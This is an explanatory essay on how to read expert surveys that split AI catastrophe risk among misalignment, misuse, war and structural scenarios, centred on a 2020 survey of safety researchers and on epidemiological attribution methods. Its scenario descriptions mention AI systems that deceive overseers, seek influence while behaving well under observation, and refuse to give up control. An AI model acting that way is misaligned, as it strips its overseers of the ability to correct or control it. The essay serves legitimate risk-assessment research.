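# Expert surveys that split AI catastrophe risk among scenarios, and how to read them

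## What these surveys ask

Since the early 2010s, researchers have surveyed experts on the chance that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction. Some later surveys also ask whether the catastrophe would come from AI systems escaping human control, people deliberately using AI to do harm, war, or competition whose damage nobody intended. The answers are reported to the public as percentages, which are easy to misread. For example, a hypothetical headline saying that experts put 30% of AI catastrophe risk on misuse could mean that misuse accounts for 30% of whatever probability they give to a catastrophe, that they see a 30% chance of a catastrophe through misuse, or that 30% of them named misuse as their chief worry. "Catastrophe" can also mean the end of humanity in one survey and a hundred billion dollars of losses in another.

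The earliest surveys raised fewer of these difficulties because they asked for a single number. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* begins the history with Müller and Bostrom, who polled people with varying claims to AI expertise between 2012 and 2014, and continues with a larger survey by Grace and colleagues in 2016 and 2017. Both surveys asked how likely a very bad outcome was, but not how it would come about. Most people who worried about AI at the time had in mind the scenario described by Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which a machine quickly becomes far more capable than people and pursues goals of its own.

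By 2020, critics had pointed out flaws in that story and other writers had proposed alternatives, including Paul Christiano's accounts of many AI systems gradually taking over decisions and Allan Dafoe's work on wars that AI makes more likely. Two people who both expected a catastrophe could now have quite different scenarios in mind. So in August 2020, for *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, Carlier, Clarke and Schuett asked researchers in AI safety and governance to suppose that an AI catastrophe had happened and say which scenario it was. They hoped the answers would help people decide which scenarios deserved more analysis.

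### Four kinds of scenario

A misalignment scenario is a catastrophe that AI systems cause by pursuing goals their developers and users did not intend. In a small-scale example from Astral Codex Ten, a robot policeman told to reduce the crime rate makes it as hard as possible for people to report crimes, then deceives anyone who might close the loophole. If systems like that are put in charge of companies, ministries and armies, people may no longer have the power to correct anything by the time they notice how far the reported figures have drifted from the facts.

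In a misuse scenario, people deliberately use AI to do harm. The usual example is a terrorist group that designs a pathogen with the help of AI and releases it. Misuse need not be violent. It also includes a dictatorship using AI to predict and crush all dissent and so stay in power permanently.

A war scenario is a war between human states that AI causes or makes much worse. For example, one government might use AI to track another's missile submarines, and the other, afraid of losing its ability to retaliate, might strike first. Nobody in this scenario fights an AI system, and the warheads may be decades old. Surveys classify war differently. Carlier, Clarke and Schuett made it a separate option. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026), which put a similar question to language models instead of people, listed automated warfare among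 the examples of an "AI race".

The structural scenario is a catastrophe that arises from the setting in which people build and use AI, such as competition between companies or states, without any one actor intending it. For example, several companies race to sell AI systems that manage other businesses. Each would like to test its product for longer, but would lose customers to the others if it waited. After some years, much of the economy depends on systems that nobody has tested properly, and they all fail at once.

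The term comes from Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, who thought it too narrow to divide AI risks into misuse and accidents, as is usual. They used "accidents" to mean harm from AI systems that behave in unintended ways. This is a wider class than misalignment, since a self-driving car that mistakes a pedestrian for a shadow has an accident without pursuing any goal of its own. They argued that both labels draw attention to the last step before the harm, the person who misused the technology or the system that malfunctioned, when the chain of causes is often much longer. Their example was the railways of 1914. On one prominent but contested account of the origins of the First World War, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise fast and completely or not at all. This helped turn a crisis into a general war, although the trains ran as their builders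 intended and nobody misused them.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe also gave a rough test for a structural cause. It makes sense to look at a person if a change in their behaviour would have greatly reduced the risk, but if the risk would have been about the same with anyone else in their position, the cause lies in the situation. They compared this to an avalanche, where it can be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving.

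Their best case study is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018, which was an accident but also had structural causes, and so shows how awkward the test is for sorting events into separate categories. Commentators at first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators then found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, but that engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared an oversensitive car would look bad beside its competitors. The engineers were also under pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit.

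In *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, Jess Whittlestone and a co-author argue that structure is primarily a way of looking at any risk. On this view, they say, it makes no sense to ask what proportion of existential risk from AI is structural, because incentives play some part in nearly every accident and misuse. They add that researchers can still call a risk structural when incentives matter especially, but that the category then has vague edges. This objection is relevant to every survey that lists competition or structure as one option among others.

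### Total probability and conditional share

A total probability is the chance that an AI catastrophe happens at all. A conditional share is the probability that the catastrophe is of a given kind, supposing that one happens:

share of misuse = probability of a catastrophe through misuse ÷ probability of any AI catastrophe

A respondent who puts the total risk of an AI catastrophe at 10% and assigns 30% of that risk to misuse estimates a 3% chance of a catastrophe through misuse. Another respondent who puts the total at 0.1% and also assigns 30% to misuse estimates a 0.03% chance, a hundred times smaller. A table of shares would show 30% for both.

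A scenario's share can also change when its probability doesn't. Suppose our first respondent's 10% consists of 6 points for misalignment, 3 for misuse and 1 for structural scenarios. If better training methods then persuade him to lower misalignment to 2 points, his total drops to 6% and the share for misuse rises from 30% to 50%, although he thinks a misuse catastrophe is just as likely as before.

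The research organisation AI Impacts has come close to asking for both probabilities needed to calculate misalignment's share of AI catastrophe risk. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) gave each respondent one of three similar questions. The first was about the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The second was about the chance of the same outcomes from "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", and the third limited the first question to the next 100 years. Catastrophes from loss of control are a subset of those from AI advances, so dividing the second probability by the first would give something like misalignment's share. However, nobody answered more than one question, so this share can't be calculated for any single respondent.

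### Options that overlap and options that leave gaps

Shares add up to 100% only if the options meet two conditions. The first is that the options are exhaustive, meaning that together they cover every case. Suppose a form for recording the causes of house fires has four boxes: cooking, smoking, electrical fault and arson. These are not exhaustive, because a fire started by a candle fits none of them. Adding a fifth box for "other" fixes this.

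The options on a fire report are mutually exclusive if no single fire fits two of them, and adding another option won't make them so. When a cooker's thermostat fails and the oil in the pan catches fire, "cooking" and "electrical fault" are both correct. If the officer filling in the report ticks both, the year's percentages add up to more than 100%. If she may tick only one, they add up to exactly 100%, but the size of each depends on her rule for such cases, which she may have adopted without noticing. Every survey that divides AI catastrophes by kind relies on such a rule, even if the rule is unstated.

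Lists of AI scenarios have both gaps and overlaps. In the comments on a forum post, *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, one commenter read the post as saying that much of the risk may come from events that are negligent but not intended, and that these fall between "accident" and "misuse". Rohin Shah replied that people happily call something an accident and still blame a company for it, as they did with Boeing after the 737 MAX crashes. So whether a list with those two options has a gap depends on how the reader understands "accident". An "other" option would cover the disputed cases, but Kauk's list of four causes (malicious use, an AI race, organisational failures and rogue AI) doesn't have one.

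Scenarios can overlap. Suppose a company neglects its security because it is racing its rivals. A hostile group steals its most capable model and uses it to attack a country's power grid, and the model keeps attacking new targets after the thieves try to stop it. This catastrophe counts as structural, as misuse and as misalignment. It may also be that the catastrophe would not have happened without each of these factors, in which case the fractions of catastrophes that depend on each cause can add up to more than 100%.

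### Three ways to answer

The 2020 survey used a constant-sum question, in which each respondent divides 100% among the options. Each answer is therefore a set of conditional shares, which is what most readers imagine when they see a percentage for misuse. Respondents cannot give more to misuse without taking something from another option, and the format works properly only when the options are exclusive and exhaustive. The AI Impacts question meets this condition. Its respondents spread 100% over the possible long-run effects of human-level machine intelligence, from extremely good to extremely bad, and any one future has a single place on that scale. A list of causes can overlap, because a stolen model that runs out of control could fall under more than one of them.

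Other researchers have respondents rate each risk separately. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, did this with 24 risks in a Delphi study, in which experts answer in several rounds and read one another's reasons between rounds. The ratings can add up to more or less than 100%. A respondent who thinks that one disaster would fall under two of the risks can count it in both, and Saeri, Graham and colleagues acknowledge that some of their risks overlap. A rating of 15% for one risk means a 15% chance of catastrophic harm from it, and dividing that rating by the sum of all 24 would not give the risk's share of the total chance of catastrophe.

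In the remaining format, respondents choose one main cause. Kauk instructed the language models to "choose exactly ONE" of the four. The published percentage for each cause is the share of answers that name it, which doesn't show how close the choice was. Suppose a hundred people all assign 40% of the risk to misalignment, 35% to misuse and 25% to structural scenarios. If the survey asks them to divide 100% among the causes, the results will match those shares. If it asks them to choose one cause, the results will be 100% for misalignment and 0% for misuse.

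Some surveys ask respondents to rank concerns rather than split risk among scenarios, but their headline percentages look like shares of risk. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), which announces a survey of US national security professionals, reports the percentage of respondents who placed adversarial misuse of AI among their top three concerns. If everyone names three concerns, such percentages add up to 300% over the whole list. They also refer to threats to US national security, which need not be catastrophes. The same survey has a separate question about an AI catastrophe.

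### Which catastrophe

Even when surveys give clean conditional shares, they differ greatly in which event those shares divide up. One more event definition comes from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which subject specialists and "superforecasters", generalists with a record of accurate predictions, tried to persuade each other. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the tournament. It had two thresholds, and the one for "extinction" did not require that literally everyone die, as Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* explains.

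| Survey | Event | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Carlier, Clarke and Schuett, 2020 | An existential catastrophe that humanity could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently | No date in the definition |
| AI Impacts surveys (Grace and colleagues) | Human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | No date; 100 years in one version |
| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (Karger and colleagues) | Catastrophe: more than 10% of humans die within five years. Extinction: fewer than 5,000 people remain | By 2030, 2050 and 2100 |
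| Delphi study (Saeri and colleagues) | More than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable intangible harm | Late 2025 to late 2030 |
| Institute for Security and Technology | At least 10 million deaths | By 2050 |

Ten per cent of humanity is about 800 million people, so the tournament's lower threshold is some 800 times the death toll required in the Delphi study, where a purely financial disaster can also qualify. The 2020 definition is broad in a different way. A reader of the survey remarked that it seemed to include a nuclear war in 2050 that a well-aligned AI would have prevented if one had been built by then. The researchers replied that they had meant to include such cases and should have made this clear to respondents. Respondents who read the question as intended were dividing up a set of catastrophes that included some caused by too little AI, such as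 this war, which involves neither misuse of AI nor misalignment.

A share from one row of the table therefore cannot be compared directly with a share from another. A respondent might think that a small group with an engineered pathogen could kill a million people quite soon, but that only AI systems well beyond today's could end or permanently subdue humanity. For a million deaths within five years, she gives misuse 4% and misalignment 1%, so misuse's share is 80%. For extinction or disempowerment at any date, she gives misuse 1% and misalignment 4%, so misuse's share is 20%. Her answers are consistent, but a journalist who found the two shares in two surveys could easily report that experts had changed their minds about misuse.

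Counting deaths also excludes some scenarios. If AI systems took control of the world and left people alive but powerless, the event would meet the AI Impacts definition but neither of the tournament's thresholds, so a forecaster who expected it could not include it in a tournament forecast. Humanity can die out only once, but AI could cause several disasters with a million deaths each between 2025 and 2030. A respondent dividing that risk among misuse, misalignment and other scenarios would need to know whether the question was about the earliest disaster, the worst one or all of them.

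## A 2020 survey of AI safety researchers and its six options

Carlier, Clarke and Schuett sent their August 2020 online survey to 135 researchers, and 75 (56%) replied. Most of those invited worked at organisations that study AI safety or governance, such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute, and the rest were independent. As Astral Codex Ten noted, people in these jobs already think that AI could be dangerous, so their answers show how they divided up the risk, not what AI researchers in general believed. They answered more than two years before ChatGPT was released.

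The three researchers published a summary, *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, in June 2021 and offered the full results to anyone who wrote to them with a reason for wanting them. The summary includes the description of each option, so a reader can check where a respondent should have put a particular catastrophe. Some catastrophes fit two options, and others fit only "other".

### What counted as a catastrophe

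An existential catastrophe is one that ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. The survey counted one as due to AI if humanity could have avoided it by handling AI differently, and gave three kinds of case. AI might cause the catastrophe directly, or it might be a risk factor without which no catastrophe would have occurred. Humanity might also survive but use AI so badly that it falls permanently and drastically short of its potential. This last kind doesn't require any deaths, and could include a comfortable but stagnant world government that nobody can replace.

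The definition also covers catastrophes that a well-aligned AI would have prevented, such as a nuclear war, and the researchers admitted they should have explained this. One respondent recalled in the comments being unsure whether to include such catastrophes. Schuett guessed that most participants hadn't thought of them, so the results probably weren't distorted much, though he found it hard to tell.

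The effect could be considerable for a respondent who did think of it. Suppose she sees an 8% chance of a catastrophe that AI brings about and a further 2% chance of one that a good AI would have prevented. None of the five named scenarios fits the second kind. If she includes it, 20% of her answer goes to "other" and each named scenario's share drops by a fifth. If she leaves it out, "other" may get nothing, even though her beliefs are the same.

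Another commenter objected that the question combined the risk of too much AI with the risk of too little, although the two call for very different action. One of the researchers replied that in both cases humanity could have escaped by making different decisions about AI. He added that the survey was meant to find out what respondents thought had gone wrong, and that someone else could run one about what to do. This is a fair defence of the definition, but it leaves the survey's shares unable to show whether respondents wanted AI development to go faster or slower.

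### The descriptions respondents saw

The first option, "Superintelligence", was named after Nick Bostrom's 2014 book. It describes a single AI system with goals hostile to humanity that quickly becomes able to dominate the whole world, leaving a future with very little that people value. The researchers who ran the survey later thought the name was probably a mistake, because Bostrom's book describes many scenarios and this is only the one most people remember. Astral Codex Ten retold the option with "one (or a few)" systems whose goals nobody had tested, which is looser than the survey's wording. A respondent who knew the book well might have read the option just as loosely.

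The next two options came from the two parts of Paul Christiano's 2019 essay "What failure looks like". In Part 2, people accidentally train many AI systems to seek influence. These systems behave well as long as doing so keeps them switched on and in charge of things, so their developers see nothing wrong. Once the systems are capable enough, they fail catastrophically, and humans die out or permanently lose all influence over the future. In Part 1, AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of the goals people care about, like a robot policeman that lowers the number of reported crimes. Humans then permanently lose *some* influence over the future. The researchers told respondents to exclude from Part 1 any case in which "Superintelligence" or Part 2 also occurs.

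The fourth option was a war between humans that developments in AI make worse. AI had to be a necessary cause, meaning that particular catastrophe would not have happened without it. The proximate cause, the one closest to the harm, had to be deliberate human action, such as the use of nuclear or AI-enabled weapons.

The fifth option, misuse, covered catastrophes that one or more actors cause by intentionally misusing AI, except for misuse in a war that would not have occurred without developments in AI. Astral Codex Ten's examples include terrorists, dictators, and billionaires who use AI to become a permanent feudal oligarchy. The sixth option was "other scenarios", with no description.

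An assignment rule determines whether a catastrophe with several causes goes under one option or several, and the survey's descriptions mix different kinds of rule. War depended on two points in the chain of causes, and misuse depended on someone's intentions. Part 2 depended on how the AI systems came by their goals, since the training had to go wrong by accident. "Superintelligence" depended on how many systems there were and how fast they improved, but not on who built them or why. A catastrophe that fit Part 1 didn't count there if it also fit either of two other options.

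### Catastrophes with two places or none

Each of these rules is reasonable for its own option, but they work poorly together because a single event can satisfy several of them or none. The table applies the descriptions to six imaginary catastrophes.

| Catastrophe | Named scenarios it fits |
|---|---|
| A sect builds a single AI system designed to wipe out humanity, and it quickly succeeds | "Superintelligence" and misuse |
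| Two states fight over a border for reasons unrelated to AI, and one releases a pathogen that it designed with AI | War and misuse |
| Two armies use AI-controlled weapons that kill most people, and the systems then refuse to give up control to the survivors | War and Part 2 |
| An automated launch system mistakes a satellite for a missile and fires without any human decision | None |
| Automated banks, power grids and food supplies fail together, and civilisation never recovers | None |
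| A nuclear war that a well-aligned AI would have prevented | None |

The sect's catastrophe fits two of the options because the description of "Superintelligence" leaves open where the hostile goals came from. The word "accidentally" would have prevented the overlap, but it appears only in the description of Part 2.

The border war is a subtler case, since the researchers had tried to separate war from misuse. They excluded misuse in a war that would not have occurred without AI, but this war would have occurred anyway, so the case stays under misuse. It also fits the description of war, which requires only that the catastrophe would not have happened without AI, because the pathogen came from AI. Some respondents may have read the exclusion as referring to the catastrophe rather than the war, and they would have counted the case only under war.

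In the third case, the answer depends on which event counts as the catastrophe. If it is the deaths, the case belongs under war, because people who deliberately used weapons were the proximate cause. If it is the permanent loss of control, the case belongs under Part 2, provided that nobody meant the systems to seek influence. Better wording could remove some of these overlaps, but a catastrophe may still need several causes at once.

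The automated launch falls between options that seem adjacent. It involves a weapon and an AI system, but no deliberate human act, no misuse and no AI with goals of its own. A respondent worried about such accidents had to use "other" or stretch the definition of war.

Schuett acknowledged that the survey had other limitations, particularly around the mutual exclusivity of the scenarios, and the researchers summarised these limitations in a separate document. Clarke cited overlap as a reason for caution. Shortly afterwards, in 2023, a commenter, Maxime Riché, argued that the overlaps didn't seem large, especially between the three scenarios about misaligned AI and the two about war and misuse. Neither had data on how respondents had handled overlapping cases, and without it nobody can say how many percentage points a different rule for classifying them would have shifted.

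### Skipped scenarios and the 100% total

In a comment on *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, Clarke said that he and his colleagues had asked respondents not to give an estimate for any scenario they had thought about for less than an hour. The rule was a sensible guard against random guesses, but it makes the group figures harder to interpret. The median for each option may come from a different set of people, and the summary doesn't include the number of responses for each one. People who have spent an hour thinking about a scenario are also more likely to find it plausible. That may have raised all the figures a little, especially the one for "other", since a respondent could hardly think about "other scenarios" for an hour without having specific ones in mind.

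It is also unclear what respondents should have done with the probability of a scenario they skipped. Someone who skipped war because she had never thought about it might divide 100% among the remaining options, or she might reserve, say, 15% for war, so that her written answers add up to 85%.

The researchers don't say in their summary whether the form rejected answers that didn't add up to 100%. They evidently had a fixed total in mind, because they gauged disagreement by comparison with imagined respondents who put 100% on one option and 0% on the rest. If every respondent had answered every line and reached exactly 100%, the six means would also add up to 100%, apart from rounding. The five scenarios have means between 15% and 18%, and "other" has a mean of 25%, so the total is somewhere between 100% and 115%, which is too wide a range to show whether every answer added up to 100%.

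When respondents skip options, the mean answers can add up to more than 100%, even if each respondent's answers total 100%. Suppose one respondent puts a sixth on each of the six options, while a second skips four of them and puts 50% on each of the other two. The mean for those two options is 33%, and the mean for the other four, which comes from the first respondent alone, is 17%. The six means then add up to about 133%.

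### What the 75 researchers answered

The five named scenarios had similar medians, between 10% and 12.5%, although "Superintelligence" had received far more scrutiny than the others. The median for "other" was 20%.

The medians were similar across scenarios, but respondents disagreed a good deal. For "Superintelligence", a quarter of the answers were at or below 5% and a quarter were at or above 20%. The average distance of an answer from the mean was 13 percentage points for that scenario, and between 9 and 18 points across all the options. The researchers compared this with a hypothetical case of six equal groups, each certain of a different option, where the average distance would be about 28 points. The actual distances were roughly one third to two thirds of that. Every scenario also had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more.

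The researchers put more weight on the finding that 96% of respondents gave 10% or less to at least one scenario, 89% to at least two and 64% to at least three. These figures are less dramatic than they sound, because six options average under 17% each and even mild preferences can push some down to 10%. A respondent who answers 30%, 25%, 20%, 10%, 10% and 5% has fairly mild preferences but is among the 64%. The finding that 51% gave 5% or less to at least two scenarios is slightly better evidence of strong preferences.

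Respondents reported low confidence in their estimates, with a median rating of 2 on a scale from 0 (answers chosen at random) to 6 (as certain as one is about the odds of a fair die). The low confidence and the similar averages across the options are also consistent with the list itself having influenced the answers.

When the researchers added up each respondent's probabilities for the three misaligned AI scenarios ("Superintelligence", Part 1 and Part 2), the median total was 50%. Adding the three published medians instead gives between 30% and 37.5%, because medians, unlike means, need not add up. The 50% figure is the better measure of the share that the typical respondent gave to misalignment.

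Sixty-nine percent of respondents also said they had lowered their estimate for "Superintelligence" since their first year in the field. The researchers warn that these respondents may have found the scenario as plausible as before but come to expect another catastrophe to happen first. The figure also depends on respondents' memories of their earlier opinions and excludes anyone who had left the field.

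Astral Codex Ten, whose account draws on the unpublished full results, reports that people in government and policy gave more probability to war and misuse, while people in technical work gave more to the failure to solve hard optimisation problems. Judging from the graphs, the difference was roughly 10% versus 15%. Clarke also posted correlations between the scenarios, which were weak, although he thought the one-hour rule might have hidden stronger ones.

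### What "other" contained

"Other" had the highest median of all the options. The researchers reported only that some respondents had described what they meant and that most of these scenarios had no public write-up. Martin (2024), in *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, goes further because he had transcripts of all the descriptions. He dates the survey to 2019, but it is the same survey, since he links to the 2021 summary and reports the same five scenarios and the same 20% for "other". He gives the median confidence as 2 out of 7, though the seven-point scale ended at 6.

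Martin found several themes in the descriptions. Some respondents wrote about the automation of infrastructure, which could leave society fragile or cause failures between AI systems that depend on one another. Others described a slow erosion of values, institutions and human abilities. Respondents also worried about AI running bureaucracies without human oversight, and about AI making the world so stable that a very bad order could never be changed. Other scenarios involved AI systems that optimise the goals they are given and look aligned, but do harm that nobody expected.

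Most of these are structural scenarios, for which the survey had no option. The figure for "other" can't be used as the structural share, because that option also covered everything else left over. Some structural catastrophes would also have fallen under a different option, such as war if competition over AI had led to one.

At least two of Martin's themes come close to options on the list. One is systems that do well on the goal they were given while harming what people care about, which is nearly the subject of Part 1. Another is a bad order that can't be changed. A dictator could create one, which Astral Codex Ten took to be an example of misuse. Two respondents with the same future in mind may therefore have chosen different options, depending on whether they recognised it in the description.

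Martin doesn't give the number of respondents behind each theme, and he sorted the descriptions to develop his own categories of catastrophe caused by human decisions rather than AI takeover. He ended up with war, totalitarianism, "decay" (AI makes civilisation fragile) and "non-anthropocentric disasters" (futures that look acceptable but waste most of what was possible). He counted terrorism with AI-made weapons as decay, so that category includes much of what the 2020 respondents would have called misuse. In an appendix he grants that there is no sharp line between accidents and misuse, since almost nobody wants an existential catastrophe and every one involves some bad decision.

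### How others used the numbers

The survey also asked for the total probability of an AI catastrophe. According to Astral Codex Ten, the median was about 10%, and individual answers ranged from 0.1% to 100%. Two respondents who gave a scenario the same share of the risk could therefore have assigned it very different probabilities.

Astral Codex Ten then concluded that even people who work on aligning AI mostly put the chance of human extinction from unaligned AI at around 10%. But the 10% is a total that also covers war, misuse, everything under "other", and catastrophes that humanity survives. About half of it goes to the three misalignment scenarios, so the chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI would be nearer 5%, and the chance of extinction lower still. These figures are rough, since multiplying two medians doesn't give the median of the product, but the gap is still substantial.

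Within a day of the summary's publication, the keeper of a database of existential risk estimates had entered all six medians as conditional estimates. They would not make sense as one person's view, because they add up to between 70% and 82.5% rather than 100%.

Riché tried to use the shares to set priorities. He matched each scenario with a field of work that would make it less likely, and calculated that work on cooperation would be only half as valuable as work on the hard version of AI alignment, considering only the size of the problem. Clarke doubted that the survey could support this. Besides the overlap, he pointed to the respondents' uncertainty and noted that fields and scenarios don't match one to one. He thought certain kinds of better cooperation would make both war and catastrophic misalignment less likely. He recommended comparing specific plans.

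Riché answered that uncertainty alone is no reason to throw out an estimate if nobody has a better one. He is right, but his reply does not answer the objection about matching, as he partly conceded when he agreed that a more precise model would help. His calculation needs an estimate of how much each kind of work would reduce the risk of each scenario, and the 2020 survey had no question about this.

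The researchers had already written in the summary that they would do many things differently if they ran the survey again. They thought their main findings held up despite the survey's limitations, but were only one piece of evidence among many. In the comments, Schuett advised readers to treat the results cautiously, as an indication of which scenarios people in the field found most plausible.

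## Catastrophes with several necessary causes

The catastrophe with the stolen model may have required all of the race between companies, the theft and the model's refusal to stop. Even if a survey defines its options clearly, someone has to decide which option a catastrophe like that belongs under.

Epidemiologists have the same problem with diseases, and since 1976 they have been able to describe it with Kenneth Rothman's sufficient-component cause model. In this model, an outcome occurs when a complete set of causes is present. Each cause is necessary to the set, so if any one were missing, the outcome would not occur, or not until later. A different set can produce the same outcome. Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, give the example of someone whose head injury permanently disturbs their balance and who falls on an icy path many years later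 and breaks a hip. The old injury, the ice, their shoes and the lack of a handrail may all belong to the set.

A complete set of causes for an AI catastrophe would be very long, since it would include electricity and computer chips. A survey lists only a few of them. If a respondent attributes a catastrophe to "misalignment alone", she means that it needed no other cause on the survey's list.

### One set of beliefs, five answers

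Suppose a respondent imagines 100 equally likely AI catastrophes and considers four causes: misalignment, misuse, war and competitive pressure (which represents structural causes in general). Forty of the catastrophes need only one of these causes, and 60 need two.

| Causes needed | Catastrophes | Earliest cause | Proximate cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment alone | 20 | Misalignment | Misalignment |
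| Misuse alone | 10 | Misuse | Misuse |
| War alone | 10 | War | War |
| Competitive pressure and misalignment | 30 | Competitive pressure | Misalignment |
| War and misalignment | 15 | War | Misalignment |
| Competitive pressure and misuse | 15 | Competitive pressure | Misuse |

In the group of 30, a company that can't afford another year of testing releases a system with dangerous goals of its own. In the war cases, a government hands control of its forces to an AI system during the fighting and never gets it back. In the last group, companies cut back on safeguards to keep up with one another, and terrorists use one of the poorly guarded models to design a pathogen. In all 60 mixed cases, removing either cause would have prevented the catastrophe.

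The respondent must now divide the risk among the causes. If she goes by the proximate cause, she assigns 65 catastrophes to misalignment (its own 20, the 30 that began with competition and the 15 that began with war), 25 to misuse (10 + 15), only war's own 10 to war, and none to competitive pressure.

If she instead assigns each mixed case to its earliest cause, misalignment gets only the 20 it caused alone, and misuse gets only the 10 it caused alone. War gets 10 + 15 = 25, and competitive pressure gets 30 + 15 = 45. If she splits each mixed case equally between its two causes, misalignment gets 20 + 15 + 7.5 = 42.5, misuse and war get 10 + 7.5 = 17.5 each, and competitive pressure gets 15 + 7.5 = 22.5.

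She could also avoid choosing between the causes by counting a catastrophe under every cause it needed or by putting all mixed cases under "other".

| Assignment rule | Misalignment | Misuse | War | Structural | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proximate cause | 65 | 25 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Earliest cause | 20 | 10 | 25 | 45 | 0 | 100 |
| Equal split | 42.5 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 22.5 | 0 | 100 |
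| Every necessary cause | 65 | 25 | 25 | 45 | 0 | 160 |
| Mixed cases under "other" | 20 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 60 | 100 |

All five rows describe the same beliefs, but structural causes rank last under the proximate-cause rule and first under the earliest-cause rule. Two people who agree about all 100 catastrophes could therefore appear to disagree deeply about the main sources of danger because they used different rules.

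### Why the total can pass 100%

The fourth row is a list of attributable fractions. An attributable fraction is the fraction of cases that would not have occurred without a given cause. As Levine (2006), in *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?*, defines it:

attributable fraction = (probability of the outcome − probability without the cause) ÷ probability of the outcome

Suppose the respondent puts the total risk of an AI catastrophe at 10%, so each of her 100 catastrophes represents 0.1 percentage points. Without misalignment, 65 of them would disappear and the risk would fall to 3.5%. The attributable fraction for misalignment is (10 − 3.5) ÷ 10 = 65%. The same calculation gives 25% for misuse, 25% for war and 45% for competitive pressure.

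These add up to 160% because each catastrophe with two causes appears under both. The excess of 60 is the number of such catastrophes. A catastrophe with three causes would appear three times and so add two to the excess.

Rothman and Greenland illustrate the same effect with invented rates of head and neck cancer. Each year there is 1 case per 100,000 people who neither smoke nor drink, 4 among people who only smoke, 3 among people who only drink and 12 among people who do both. If the people who do both had never smoked, their rate would be 3, so smoking accounts for 75% of their cases. If they had never drunk alcohol, their rate would be 4, so alcohol accounts for 67%. The two fractions add up to about 142%, and Rothman and Greenland point out that such sums have no upper limit.

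They also describe the mistake of expecting the shares of different causes to add up to 100%. In the 1970s, scientists at the US National Institutes of Health suggested in an unpublished paper that as much as 40% of cancer came from exposure at work. Some critics replied that smoking, diet, alcohol and other causes already accounted for so much that far less than 40% was left. But a cancer that needed both smoking and asbestos counts towards both figures, so a large figure for smoking doesn't limit the figure for asbestos. A reader of our respondent's proximate-cause figures could make the same mistake. The figures for misalignment, misuse and war add up to 100, so competition seems to account for none of the catastrophes, although 45 of them would not have happened without it.

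The phrase "would not have occurred" is also ambiguous about time. *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions* (Greenland and Robins, 1988) illustrates this with military personnel exposed to radiation from a nuclear test. Within 20 years, 24 of them develop leukaemia, when 18 would have done so without the test. The radiation may have caused six extra cases and had nothing to do with the others. Or it may have brought every case forward by five years, so that it contributed to all 24, although 18 of these people would still have fallen ill within the 20 years. Greenland and Robins call the share of cases that are extra the excess fraction, which is 25% under either explanation. They call the share to which the radiation contributed the etiologic fraction, which is 25% under the first explanation and 100% under the second. We can't tell from the number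 of cases which explanation is correct.

AI catastrophes can pre-empt one another in much the same way. Suppose that in 10 of the 25 catastrophes that needed misuse, a misaligned system would have ended humanity a few years later if the terrorists had not struck first. Misuse still contributed to all 25, but preventing it would have avoided catastrophe in only 15.

The effect grows with the length of the period. Greenland and Robins note that rabies has an excess fraction of zero for deaths over 120 years, because its victims would all have died of something else by then. Similarly, if a survey question had no end date, a respondent who is certain that an AI catastrophe would eventually happen even if any one cause were removed would have to give every cause an excess fraction of zero. The 100-catastrophe example assumes that no other catastrophe would replace a prevented one.

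### Dividing the shared cases

If the shares have to add up to 100%, each mixed case must be assigned to one cause or divided. Greenland and Robins describe this problem in compensation for lung cancer. Some people develop the disease only because they both smoked and worked with asbestos. If the party responsible for each exposure pays its attributable fraction of the patient's loss, the payments can add up to more than the loss. Greenland and Robins show how to avoid this by fixing the proportion of these joint cases each party pays for, but they call the choice of that proportion "a legal rather than a scientific problem". Both exposures were necessary to every joint case, so the medical facts give no reason to charge one party more than the other. They add that the courts usually made the party responsible for the asbestos pay in full.

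The respondent's choice can be written as a single number in the same way. Let *w* be the portion of each mixed catastrophe that she gives to its proximate cause, with the rest going to the earliest cause. Her shares are then:

- misalignment: 20 + 45*w*
- misuse: 10 + 15*w*
- war: 25 − 15*w*
- structural: 45 − 45*w*

Setting *w* = 1 gives the proximate-cause figures, *w* = 0 gives the earliest-cause figures, and *w* = ½ gives the equal split. Structural causes get a larger share than misalignment when *w* is below about 0.28. Her beliefs about AI do not determine *w*.

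The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, is a standard way of dividing a joint result among contributors, and it provides a principled argument for an equal split. The calculation removes the four causes one after another, credits each with the catastrophes that disappear when it is removed, and averages the results over all 24 possible orders.

Removing competitive pressure first prevents 45 catastrophes. Removing war next prevents another 25, then misalignment 20 and misuse 10. These are the earliest-cause figures. The reverse order gives the proximate-cause figures, which are 25 for misuse, 65 for misalignment, 10 for war and 0 for competitive pressure. The average of the two orders is 42.5 for misalignment, 17.5 each for misuse and war, and 22.5 for competitive pressure, the same as the equal split. Averaging all 24 orders gives the same result, because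 a catastrophe with two causes counts towards one of them in any given order and the other in the reverse order, so each cause gets half.

Other researchers fix the order of the risk factors in advance. The method in *Partitioning the population attributable fraction for a sequential chain of effects* uses that order to divide a total attributable fraction among them. This is reasonable when everyone agrees on the order, but choosing between the proximate and the earliest cause already means choosing an order.

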